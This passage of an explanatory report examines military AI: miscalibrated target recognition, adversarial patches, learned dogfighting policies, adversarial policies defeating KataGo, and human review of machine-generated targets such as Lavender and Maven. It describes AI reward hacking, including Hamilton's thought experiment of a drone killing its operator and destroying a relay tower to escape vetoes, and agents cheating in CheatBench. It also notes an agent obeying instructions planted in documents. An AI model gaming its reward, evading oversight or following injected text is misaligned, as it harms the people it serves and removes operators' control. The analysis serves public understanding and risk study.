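ECE = Σₘ (*n*ₘ/*N*) × |accuracyₘ − average scoreₘ|

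Here *n*ₘ is the number of predictions in group *m* and *N* is the total. Suppose a program makes 600 predictions with an average score of 0.9, of which 80% are right, and 400 with an average score of 0.6, of which 60% are right. The error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06, or 6 percentage points. If Simpson's two percentages are averages over the same test, the Air Force program's error was about 65 percentage points.

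Good calibration in one setting doesn't carry over to another. In *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), a network trained to read digits from two collections of images had a calibration error of about 1.5 points on those collections and 16.2 on a third. A change in the share of objects that are targets is enough to make scores miscalibrated, even if every object looks the same as before. If half the objects are targets, a score of 0.9 might be right nine times in ten. The same score would be right only one time in twelve if one object in a hundred were a target.

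Engineers can recalibrate a program by rescaling its scores to match its accuracy on labelled examples. This requires labelled examples from the new conditions, which an army entering a new theatre may not have. Recalibration also does not improve the recognition itself. In one experiment that *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* reviews, recalibration improved the match between scores and results in simulated fog, but fog still made the detector worse at locating objects.

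A model that is perfectly calibrated on average can still be dangerously overconfident in some conditions. Suppose 80% of the predictions scored at 0.9 come from open country and are all right, while the other 20% come from woodland and are right half the time. Overall, 90% are right and the calibration error is zero, but a commander in woodland who trusted those predictions would be wrong half the time.

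### Objects nobody trained it on

Many classifiers can only assign an object to one of a fixed list of categories. A standard final step, called softmax, turns the network's raw scores into probabilities that add up to one. If the raw scores for tank, truck and bus are 4, 1 and 0, the probability of a tank is about 94%. If they are −6, −9 and −10, it is still 94%, because softmax depends only on the differences between the scores. The classifier can therefore give a high probability of "tank" to a combine harvester that resembles none of the three.

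A common safeguard is to reject anything with a low top score. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) observes that this assumes unknown objects will get low scores, but the example shows that they can get high ones. Researchers have developed better methods, some of which look for unusual patterns of activity inside the network. But rejecting unfamiliar objects tends to conflict with accepting familiar ones in unfamiliar conditions. In *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, Li and Shelhamer (2026) tested methods that let a network keep learning from the images it processes in use. The methods struggled to do both at once, and they imperfectly filtered unknown objects out of the images they learned from.

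Such alarms can vary widely between networks. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), the same test flagged about half of 1,345 radar images of military vehicles as unfamiliar with one trained network and more than nine-tenths with another, although on average the networks classified these images very well. A weapon that stopped at every such warning would rarely attack anything, and its designers would be under pressure to make the warning less sensitive.

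Peper and colleagues had more success in telling familiar conditions from changed ones, but only in their simple simulations.

### Opponents who adapt

Enemies deliberately try to fool detectors, and old methods such as camouflage and decoys still work against software. Learned recognition adds another weakness, because changes that a person would hardly notice or would dismiss as decoration can alter a network's output. Published tests have demonstrated this on digital images and physical objects. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) argues that the vulnerability of aerial detectors needs study as a security problem as well as an accuracy problem.

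Defences have improved somewhat. Training a network on known tricks makes it more resistant to them, and *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* describes a rejection method that also catches many deliberately misleading images. Combining several kinds of sensor should help, since an enemy has to fool all of them. But researchers have repeatedly defeated published defences after studying how they worked, and an enemy who captures a weapon can study and defeat its defences in the same way.

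This makes any fixed test set a less reliable guide to performance in combat. Suppose software makes one error in 1,000 test images. An enemy who works out what caused that error can try to reproduce it on every vehicle. The error rate in combat could then approach 100%, while the error rate on the test set stays at one in 1,000. The tester can add the new trick to the next test, but by then the enemy may be using a different one.

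### When nobody knows the right label

All these measurements depend on having a correct label for each image. Labelling is tedious and expensive, even for images of vehicles. Manson told The Wire China that Maven first relied on volunteers from the armed services, whose labels were inconsistent and who sometimes scrawled expletives on the images. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency now has a $700 million contract just for labelling.

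Money doesn't solve the problem when the targets are people. The agency's director told The Cipher Brief that targeting has to distinguish combatants from non-combatants, but that distinction legally depends on conduct and circumstances. A sleeping soldier is a lawful target, but a soldier unconscious from wounds is not, nor is one who has clearly shown an intention to surrender, as long as they do nothing hostile and don't try to escape. The sleeping soldier and the unconscious one may look identical from above. A man with a rifle may be a fighter or a farmer guarding his animals, and the evidence that would settle which he is may be outside the frame or date from an hour before the picture was taken.

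Software can recognise some states from visible shapes. Tsourveloudis's test categories include working and non-working chimneys, which differ only in whether there is smoke. Smoke is visible, but an intention to surrender has to be inferred, and a longer video helps only if the person's conduct makes that intention clear.

That leaves a developer with poor sources of labels. Actors can stage surrenders and injuries. In one of the image sets that Vinaykumar and Kamasani used, for example, actors played injured or lost people. The labels are then correct because the developer knows what each actor was playing, but the software learns what surrender looks like when actors perform it. Investigations after real attacks can sometimes establish who the victims were, but they cover few cases, mostly those where something went wrong.

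The remaining option is to ask analysts for their opinion. The test then measures how often the software agrees with the analysts, whether or not they are right. If they mislabel 10% of the people, software that copies them perfectly will score 100% but be right 90% of the time, while software that is always right will score 90%.

People face the same ambiguity, so it doesn't by itself show that they would do better. But because of it, nobody can state a meaningful error rate for recognising surrender the way they can for recognising a type of truck.

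A similar problem arises with buildings, because their use can change while their appearance doesn't. On 28 February 2026 an American cruise missile struck a school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing at least 168 people. Air Force Times reports that the building had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound until a wall separated the two some time between 2013 and 2016. Sources briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that the coordinates came from outdated intelligence. Former officials blamed people rather than AI, but a recognition program trained on the same records would have learned the same wrong label.

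### How much easier tanks and ships are

Using learned recognition only for objects such as tanks, missile launchers and warships answers much of the labelling objection. The shape of these objects reflects their purpose, and a tester can park a real tank in a field and know the correct label.

The evidence so far doesn't show that software can recognise military targets reliably, although the problem has become easier. The Air Force program made its errors when looking for missiles, and Maven identified tanks correctly about 60% of the time, while even soldiers managed only 84%. Photographs of foreign missile launchers are much scarcer than photographs of pedestrians, so the software has fewer examples to learn from. Better networks and more data can reduce these errors, as retraining did in Ukraine.

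Some earlier problems with judging a target's state and context also remain. Manson told The Wire China that Maven's algorithms in Ukraine couldn't recognise that a tank had lost its turret, so they were no use for judging whether an attack had worked. A weapon with the same weakness might attack a wreck, perhaps with rescuers around it. A tank's shape also doesn't show whether its crew is surrendering, or which side it belongs to when both armies use the same model.

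American planners think the case for automated engagement is strongest at sea, Manson says in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), a podcast with a machine-made transcript. They argue that if commercial ships have had time to leave an area, everything still there is essentially hostile, so the software only has to detect that something is present. This is a reasonable way to reduce the risk of error, but it works by making recognition less necessary. Safety then depends on whether every fishing boat received the warning and was able to leave, and on keeping track of one's own ships.

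Recognition at sea has not been easy so far either. The algorithms sometimes identified Chinese destroyers, well enough for a demonstration to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. But Manson says automatic target recognition on the drones themselves "has not been successful", and on a boat with a single camera, a drop of spray on the lens can interrupt tracking.

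## Combat policies learned in simulation, 2019 to 2026

Engineers train software to fly dogfights using reinforcement learning, in which the software learns by trial and error to raise a score. The learned solvers for weapon assignment were trained the same way. Nobody can label the right moves in advance, as people label pictures for recognition software, because the best move depends on what the other aircraft does next. Since 2019, the best-documented military use of reinforcement learning has been flying fighter aircraft, first in simulators and then in a real jet.

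### State, action, reward and policy

Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe one such program, which Lockheed Martin built for an American competition. The state is the information the software receives at a given moment, such as the position, speed and orientation of both aircraft. An action is a setting of the throttle and control surfaces. The reward function turns what happens into a number, for instance the amount of damage done to the opponent. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, and it is usually a neural network. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

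E[*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ],

where *r*₁ is the reward at the first step and *r*ₙ the reward at the last.

In the competition, the software acted 50 times per simulated second and a fight could last five minutes, so one fight could contain 15,000 actions. The score doesn't show which of those actions mattered, so the software has to learn this from many fights.

An untrained policy acts mostly at random, which would soon destroy a real aircraft. It also needs far more practice than any pilot gets. Lockheed Martin ran billions of simulated engagements overnight for a 2025 project, according to Autonomy Global's *Burning Down the Miracles*. A billion one-minute engagements would take about 1,900 years in real time. The policy therefore learns almost everything in a simulator, and it learns the simulator's errors too.

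### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials to see whether software could fly a simulated F-16 in a one-on-one gunfight. Eight teams qualified. DARPA (2020) reported that on 20 August 2020 the winning program, by the company Heron Systems, beat an F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger in five straight fights. Banger, who flew with a virtual-reality headset and a joystick, never fired a shot, according to the Center for Public Integrity. Lockheed Martin's program, which came second in the tournament, also won 5–0 against a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course.

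Five wins in five independent fights rule out only win rates below about 55%. Heron's record against other programs, 213 kills for 16 losses, is better evidence of its strength. A program can have a perfect score against one person and still lose many fights to other programs. The version of Lockheed Martin's program that won every fight against the instructor-course graduate had lost 57 of 300 test fights before the final, against three earlier or simpler programs by the same team.

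The rules also favoured the software. The simulator gave each program the exact position, speed and orientation of its opponent, with no sensor errors. Aviation Today (2020) noted that this never happens in real combat. The simulator counted damage whenever the opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a narrow cone in front of the aircraft's nose, so the programs did not have to hit anything with bullets.

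Some of the winning tactics would have broken the rules human pilots train under. Air Force instructions prohibit F-16 pilots from passing within 500 feet of each other and restrict the angle at which they fire the gun. Air Force Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* reports that Heron's program stayed within the F-16's physical limits but didn't have to follow these instructions, which helped it win. A pilot might also ignore them in a real war, but habits formed over years of training are hard to drop during one afternoon in a simulator.

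### The X-62A and the gap between simulation and flight

In December 2022 the same DARPA programme moved its software into the X-62A, an F-16 modified to imitate other aircraft, as DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes. DefenseScoop (2024) counts 21 test flights up to September 2023. Two pilots stayed in the cockpit for safety. According to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*, engineers updated the software overnight and flew it the next morning, changing more than 100,000 lines during the tests.

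In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, then moved to offensive ones and finally to nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, as The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* reports. If that was their closing speed, they were little more than a second from a collision. The distance was still four times the 500-foot limit that the AlphaDogfight programs could ignore. DARPA didn't announce which aircraft won.

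In the flights at Edwards Air Force Base, a learned policy controlled a real fighter close to another one without an accident, which nobody had shown before. The base presents the flights as proof that aviation can use such software safely, but they are weaker evidence than that. The team changed nearly 5,000 lines of code per flight, so it was testing a series of programs, none of which flew for long, and safety pilots helped keep the aircraft safe.

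A policy is hard to move out of the simulator because it has learned to exploit details of the simulated world, and the real world has different air, sensors and delays. Changing the processor can also affect the result. When Pope and colleagues ran the same network on the same inputs with two types of graphics processor, the outputs differed by roughly 0.000001. These differences recurred 50 times a second and sometimes turned a win into a loss. The team dealt with this by cutting off the last decimal places, though they could only guess at the cause. Unless a developer takes such precautions, a test on one computer may not be valid for the same software on another.

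### The tests of 2025 and 2026

In the Have Remy project, the US Air Force Test Pilot School and Lockheed Martin tested throughout 2025 whether a policy for evading missiles, trained in simulation, would also work on a real aircraft, the X-62A. According to Aerospace America, the training simulations were simplified and their conditions randomly varied. The missiles in the flight tests were also simulated. Defense One (2026) reports that the aircraft received an artificial warning and began to evade without any action by the pilot.

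Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* says that more than 100 test points demonstrated "robust" transfer from simulation to flight. According to Autonomy Global, the aircraft turned at just under 6 g, close to its limit, and stayed above its minimum speed without the pilots having to intervene. Engineers recreated unwanted behaviour in the simulator and, according to The Aviationist (2026), put corrected code into the aircraft within hours. The tests therefore measured whether the policy flew the jet as intended and within limits, but they couldn't measure how often it would survive a missile because no real missile was used.

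A second project, HAVE HEAT, replaced artificial target data with a real sensor. In April 2026 the X-62A used an infrared pod to follow a T-38 training jet, and a learned policy flew the X-62A into a position to attack. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights and calls the system reliable, but doesn't give the number of attempts. Kohler's account for the Air Force, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, has no figures. Even if all the attempts succeeded and were independent, 27 successes would still be consistent with a failure rate of about 10%.

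The parallel HAVE HOLIDAYS tests included safety rules, a form of run-time monitor, that stop an aircraft's software from exceeding limits its users set. They also put another company's software on the aircraft. The next upgrade will add a radar, according to The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026).

The Air Force intends to use autonomous flight in its collaborative combat aircraft, jet-powered drones that accompany crewed fighters. Stassis (2026), in *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*, reports that in July 2026 one of these drones, Anduril's YFQ-44A, fired an inert air-to-air missile at a virtual target. Earlier flights had checked how the drone handled with the missile attached and whether the data link to the weapon worked. ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* reports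 that in October an F-22 pilot gave a YFQ-44A broad instructions, which its software turned into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. Airforce Technology's *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* reports that a rival drone from General Atomics released a missile from its internal bay in November.

These tests showed that the aircraft, weapons and radio links work together. They produced no public figures on the software's combat performance, and the announcements don't specify how much of the software is learned and how much is hand-written rules.

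### When the score is not what the commander wants

A reward function is meant to represent a commander's aims, and a policy learns to raise its score on that function whether or not doing so serves those aims. Researchers call a mismatch between the reward function and the aims "reward misspecification".

Suppose a designer awards 10 points for destroying an enemy vehicle and deducts 5 for destroying a civilian one. If *p* is the probability that a vehicle belongs to the enemy, attacking raises the expected score whenever

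10*p* − 5(1 − *p*) > 0,

that is, whenever *p* is above one-third. A well-trained policy will therefore attack many vehicles that are more likely to be civilian than military. To make it hold fire below 99%, the designer would have to deduct 990 points. Even then everything depends on the estimate of *p*. A policy that relied on estimates as overconfident as those of the Air Force's experimental recognition program would attack wrongly however carefully someone had chosen the penalty.

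The AlphaDogfight programs show how strongly the score affects behaviour. The competition's own reward counted only damage, which an untrained policy may never inflict, so Pope and colleagues added other rewards and penalties. One of their policies earned points for getting behind its opponent. Two others, which earned no such points, learned to attack from every side, including head-on. When human pilots train in real aircraft, a head-on pass endangers both of them. A simulated pass carries no such danger, so the risk affects what a policy learns only if the score includes it.

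The simulator also awarded a win if the opponent dropped below 1,000 feet, though a real aircraft at 900 feet can still fight. The version Lockheed Martin entered won 191 of its 300 test fights, eight of them this way. The Next Web (2020) reported a related worry that Heron's program might have learned to rely on some artefact of the simulator.

The most famous example comes from a simulation that was never run. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then in charge of AI test and operations for the US Air Force, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. In his account, the drone killed its operator for vetoing some attacks, and when it began to lose points for that, it destroyed the communications tower that relayed the operator's orders. Many news sites reported this as a real test. The Air Force denied having run any such simulation,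 and Hamilton said he had misspoken and was describing a thought experiment.

The reasoning behind the story is sound. If a veto lowers the score and nothing in the reward protects the operator, preventing vetoes raises the score. But a policy can learn only tactics that its simulator allows, so someone would have had to program the operator and the tower as things the drone could bomb. Anyone who watched a replay would also have noticed the attack. A policy that learned to fire slightly early, because operators tend to veto late, would be much harder to catch.

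Researchers now look for such behaviour deliberately. *CheatBench* (2026) tests general-purpose AI agents on winning chess and Go positions, but also gives them access to files and outside connections that could let them win without playing well.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

A policy can also pursue the right goal, win nearly all its games and still have a weakness that an opponent can exploit every time. The best evidence comes from Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself and is far better than any human.

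Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat the Go program KataGo. They could run copies of KataGo and see its responses, but not its internal numbers. Their first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the rules for computer Go. A hand-written rule fixed this, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games.

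The team repeated the attack on the repaired program and found a more serious weakness. The new adversary got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 97% of 1,000 games against an unrepaired KataGo that examined about 4,000 positions per move, which is enough to play well above human level. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good consumer hardware, the adversary still won 36 of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before losing the ring.

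The adversary is a poor player and loses to amateurs. A Go expert on the team learned its strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions. KataGo soon beat the original adversary, but the adversary won again after further training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. One was nine rounds of training in which an adversary looked for new attacks and KataGo learned to resist them. The other was a different type of neural network. They trained new adversaries against each defence.

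| Repair | Positions examined per move | Games won by the new adversary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4,096 | 97% |
| Practice on ring positions, version of May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

More search usually helps the defender. *Beyond the Board*, the team's own summary, reports that the adversary won only 27% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. But that version also had an unrelated weakness of giving away two stones for no reason. Another adversary exploited this to win 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, which is still enough for superhuman play.

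*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) proposes a mixed network design that evaluates ring positions more accurately. Its evidence comes from positions in 24 games played by the original adversary, and KataGo's first repair also did well against that adversary.

These results don't prove that air-combat policies have comparable weaknesses. Go is a game, and the researchers could play against the program they attacked as often as they liked. An enemy could do that only with a captured or stolen copy. Repair also takes relatively little computing once someone has found an attack. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much as learning to resist them.

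Even so, the comparison should worry a buyer. Go has simple rules, perfect information and a clear winner, so a robust program should be easier to build for Go than for air combat. Wang and colleagues also cite earlier attacks of the same kind on policies for simulated robots. The adversary trained on KataGo won about 6% and 4% of its games against two other Go programs that it had not trained against. Easy repairs are also less comforting in a war, where an air force may learn of the weakness by losing aircraft while the rest of its aircraft run the same policy.

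Ordinary testing would probably not have found the flaw. KataGo had been public since 2019, and enthusiasts and professionals played against it constantly, apparently without anyone exploiting it. An air-combat policy that has flown a few dozen times against cooperative test pilots has been tested far less.

### Who chose the target

The flights are good evidence that learned policies can fly a fast jet near another aircraft, stay within set limits and follow a target with a real sensor, at least under supervision in cleared airspace. This is useful even for an aircraft that never attacks, since evading a missile or avoiding a collision requires the same skill.

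None of these tests provides evidence about choosing whom to attack, because people had always made that choice before the test began. The only other aircraft in the AlphaDogfight simulator was the enemy, and the target in HAVE HEAT was a T-38 that had taken off for that purpose. The base rate of valid targets in such tests is 100%, so a false alarm is impossible. Good manoeuvring does not prevent false alarms either. The missiles that hit Flight 655 and the British Tornado steered well, but the aircraft had been misidentified.

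Developers also could not simply train a policy to choose targets lawfully in the same way. A simulator can calculate distance, angle and damage exactly, so it can score every attempt. To score an attack on a person, it would need correct information about who that person was and what they were doing, and developers of recognition software already lack a reliable source of such information.

For now, the Air Force says that its combat drones will not make this choice. DVIDS's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026), the official announcement of the July missile shot, says that a human operator will make every decision to release a weapon. It also quotes a general saying that the drones can carry out the steps of firing "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". If those parameters specify one aircraft the pilot has identified, the software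 only has to fly and shoot well. If they specify an area and a type of aircraft, the software also has to identify what it finds there.

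## Machine-generated targets and human approval, 2021 to 2026

The Air Force says a person will decide on every shot, and armed forces say much the same about decision-support software, which suggests targets but never controls a weapon. The software draws up a list of targets from material such as satellite images, intercepted calls and old reports, and an analyst or officer accepts or rejects each one. Under the American definition this software is not an autonomous weapon, because a person selects every target. But that person is a useful check only if they reject the wrong suggestions, and armed forces publish almost nothing about how often they do.

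### Gospel and Lavender

The most detailed public accounts concern Israel. Gospel, an Israeli military system, recommends mainly buildings and other sites as targets. The military acknowledged Gospel on its website in November 2023, saying the system helped analysts produce targets quickly and that people confirmed its recommendations. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in an interview that year that a targeting system, presumably Gospel, had generated 100 targets a day in the Gaza war of 2021. Analysts had previously found about 50 a year. He said the military attacked about half of the new targets.

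Lavender is software that rates people, and most public information about it comes from testimony. For *Lavender*, an article in the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine, Yuval Abraham (2024) interviewed six unnamed intelligence officers who had served in the war that began in October 2023. They said that the software gave most residents of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how closely their data resembled that of known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. At its peak it marked 37,000 people as suspected militants. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each junior suspect, mainly to check that the target was a man.

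The military denied much of this in a statement to the Guardian. It said it uses no AI system to identify "terrorist operatives" or predict who is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people cleared for attack, and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently.

In a lecture at Tel Aviv University in February 2023, the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's military signals intelligence unit, described using machine learning in 2021 to find unknown members of armed groups from the data of known ones. That makes the broadest part of the military's denial hard to accept. The lecture doesn't establish how long officers looked at each name in 2023. The only evidence on that is testimony from one side and a written rule from the other, and both could be genuine if officers broke the rule.

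### What a 10% error rate would mean

The 10% figure also comes from Abraham's officers. They said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and found that it was right about their affiliation 90% of the time. The army then approved wide use of the list. The military hasn't published the check, so nobody outside knows the exact sample size or what counted as an error.

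The 10% must be the share of names on the list that were wrong. It can't be the share of innocent adults whom the software marked, because Gaza had about 1.1 million adults, and 10% of them would be far more than the 37,000 people listed. A 10% error rate on that list means 3,700 people with no such affiliation. This would look excellent in a test report, because the software would have wrongly marked only about one in 300 of the adults who had none.

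If the staff checked 300 names and found 30 errors, sampling uncertainty alone means the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 14%, or about 2,600 to 5,200 people. The average can also hide a higher error rate among lower-scoring names. If the average was 10% but only 5% of the 17,000 highest-scoring names were wrong, the other 20,000 would contain 2,850 errors, a rate of 14%. The officers said that commanders moved the cut-off score up and down, and each time they lowered it, they would have added names from the less reliable end of the list.

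None of these numbers measures how many people were wrongly killed, since the military didn't attack everyone on the list. The true error rate may also be higher than 10%, because staff who check the software against the intelligence it used will miss any error in that intelligence. A source who had worked with Lavender's developers said that its training examples of Hamas operatives included civil-defence workers. If the people checking the sample used an equally loose definition, they would have counted such workers as correctly identified.

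### Seconds per target

American officers have described a similar pace with Maven. In Bloomberg's 2024 report on the software, an officer of the 18th Airborne Corps said he could sign off on 80 targets an hour with it, compared with 30 without it. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the corps's goal of making 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. In exercises, about 20 people matched the output of a targeting operation in the 2003 Iraq war that had needed some 2,000.

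| Setting | Time per target |
| --- | --- |
| Lavender, junior suspects, according to one officer | 20 seconds |
| Maven, 80 targets an hour | 45 seconds |
| Maven, 1,000 decisions an hour shared among 20 people | 72 seconds |
| The American officer without Maven, 30 an hour | 2 minutes |

These times aren't strictly comparable, because an American officer may be signing off on a tank that colleagues have already examined, while Lavender's list named people. The times still show why short reviews are tempting. Reviewing 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, which a few officers could manage in a week or two. At 15 minutes each, it would take 9,250 hours.

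Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that commanders use these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible (*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026). If that is the aim, a careful reviewer looks like a bottleneck. A 2021 book by a future commander of Unit 8200 used that word for the people who find and approve targets.

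### What experiments show about deference

Psychologists have measured automation bias since the 1990s, mostly outside the military. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had 80 students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Half had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, those students noticed it 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. They followed the aid's wrong recommendations 65% of the time, even though the other instruments, which they knew to be reliable, contradicted it.

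The largest experiment on a military question is in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024). It asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft in pictures as friendly or hostile. Participants made a first guess and could then change it, some after receiving a suggestion that they believed came from a human analyst or an AI system. The main result was that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, people with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Whether people changed their answers also depended on how hard the task was and whether the adviser was described as highly competent.

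This suggests that a short course on AI could make operators worse before it makes them better. The study can't show this directly, because it compared people who already differed in knowledge rather than training anyone. Its participants were also members of the public with nothing at stake.

Holbrook and colleagues (2024) studied the decision to fire more directly in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. In two experiments with more than 500 people, participants briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to remember which was which and decide whether a drone should fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, so its advice contained no information. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision about two-thirds of the time, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than chance. However, the task was deliberately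 uncertain, and someone who can't remember an image has good reason to listen to advice.

Professionals may do better, but there is little evidence that they do. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and that training or instructions don't prevent it. They also found that people monitor automation less well when they have several tasks at once, as people in most wartime operations rooms do.

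More accurate software can make human approval a less effective check. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered images resembling baggage scans. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. An officer whose software is right 99 times in 100 is likewise looking for mistakes that appear in only 1% of entries.

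### Errors that are not in the file

The people in Wolfe's experiment could have found every tool by looking longer, but a person reviewing targets often can't find a mistake that way, because the evidence of it isn't in the material they are reviewing.

Suppose that 100 proposed targets include ten errors. Two are visible in the file, for example because the picture shows a playground. The other eight come from a false record, and the file looks consistent because everything in it derives from that record. A perfect reviewer who reads only the file will reject two targets and approve 98, including the other eight errors. Doubling the review time would not change this, but a recent photograph, or a second database that doesn't copy from the first, could expose all eight.

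A person approving a target therefore needs enough time to examine it, a real possibility of refusing, and information that the software didn't supply. The Patriot crew in Kuwait had almost no such independent information. Hepworth and colleagues note that a system can influence people's decisions even if it only presents a picture of the situation and recommends nothing.

### The strike on the school in Minab

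The American strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, on 28 February 2026, is the best-known case of people approving a wrong target while using such software. The fullest account, a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), relies on unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's inquiry. In October, Pentagon officials were planning to withhold the inquiry's report until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, so outsiders can't check the unnamed officials' descriptions against it.

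All accounts put the death toll above 150. The Bloomberg investigation counted at least 123 children among the dead. Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections* gives 155 dead. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) gives the local prosecutor's count of 156, which includes 120 pupils, 26 teachers and a teacher's unborn child. The Iranian state outlet Press TV gives 168 in *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026). The highest figure, more than 170, appears in *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik that relays CNN's reporting.

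The original error was an outdated record in the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. A satellite image from 2018 showed a football pitch there with play markings. An analyst noticed changes in 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the database. According to a New York Times report relayed by NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, targeting officials used imagery that was seven years old and didn't show the school. Images from 2019 should have shown the pitch, so either the imagery was older or poorer than reported, or people looked at it and missed the signs.

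The uncorrected record went into Maven with other potential targets, and the software's recommendations for the first day included the site. Staff had needed hours to prepare such lists in earlier wars, but with Maven much of the work took minutes. Officials told Bloomberg that some personnel at Central Command, which carried out the strike, relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why they expected this. Palantir, which makes Maven, says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that nothing shows its software was at fault.

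If the officials are right, the staff took the absence of a warning to mean that a person or a system had checked. Skitka and colleagues measured this kind of automation bias when their automated aid gave no warning.

Other causes were unrelated to AI. Forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which left little time to finalise the list. The Pentagon had cut its civilian-harm teams by roughly 90%, and Central Command's from ten people to one. Nobody from those teams reviewed the site. This review was routine but not mandatory, and it might not have caught the error.

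In September, United Nations investigators found that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and that the failure went beyond negligence. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that they also found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, namely an indiscriminate attack. Their report isn't binding, and the finding on verification concerns the duty to check the target, whichever tools the attacker used.

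The public evidence supports the limited claim that reliance on AI contributed to the failure to notice a wrong record. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that the evidence doesn't show that software chose to attack a school. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, says that people make the final decision on what to attack. It is unknown whether Maven ranked the site higher than an analyst would have, or whether any image-recognition program examined it.

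### Language models as staff officers

Newer software does more than produce a ranked list. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, which is meant to use AI agents to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. Richard and colleagues describe five plausible uses for AI agents built on language models: maintaining a shared picture of ships at sea, drafting campaign plans, coordinating levels of command, linking the systems of allied countries, and proposing where to send units.

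A detector will usually make the same mistake when given the same image again, so testers can count its errors image by image. Each step an agent takes depends on the one before, and an agent can fail in ways that a detector can't.

In the planning example, two staffs with the same problem may receive different options, even if neither has made an error, because two runs from the same starting point can end differently. An officer who sees one plan can't tell whether the agent would propose it nine times in ten or once in ten. The system that maintains the picture of activity at sea also decides what information it lacks and which sensors to query, so the picture can look complete because the system didn't check the right place. Worse, it may treat an instruction in a document it reads as an order.

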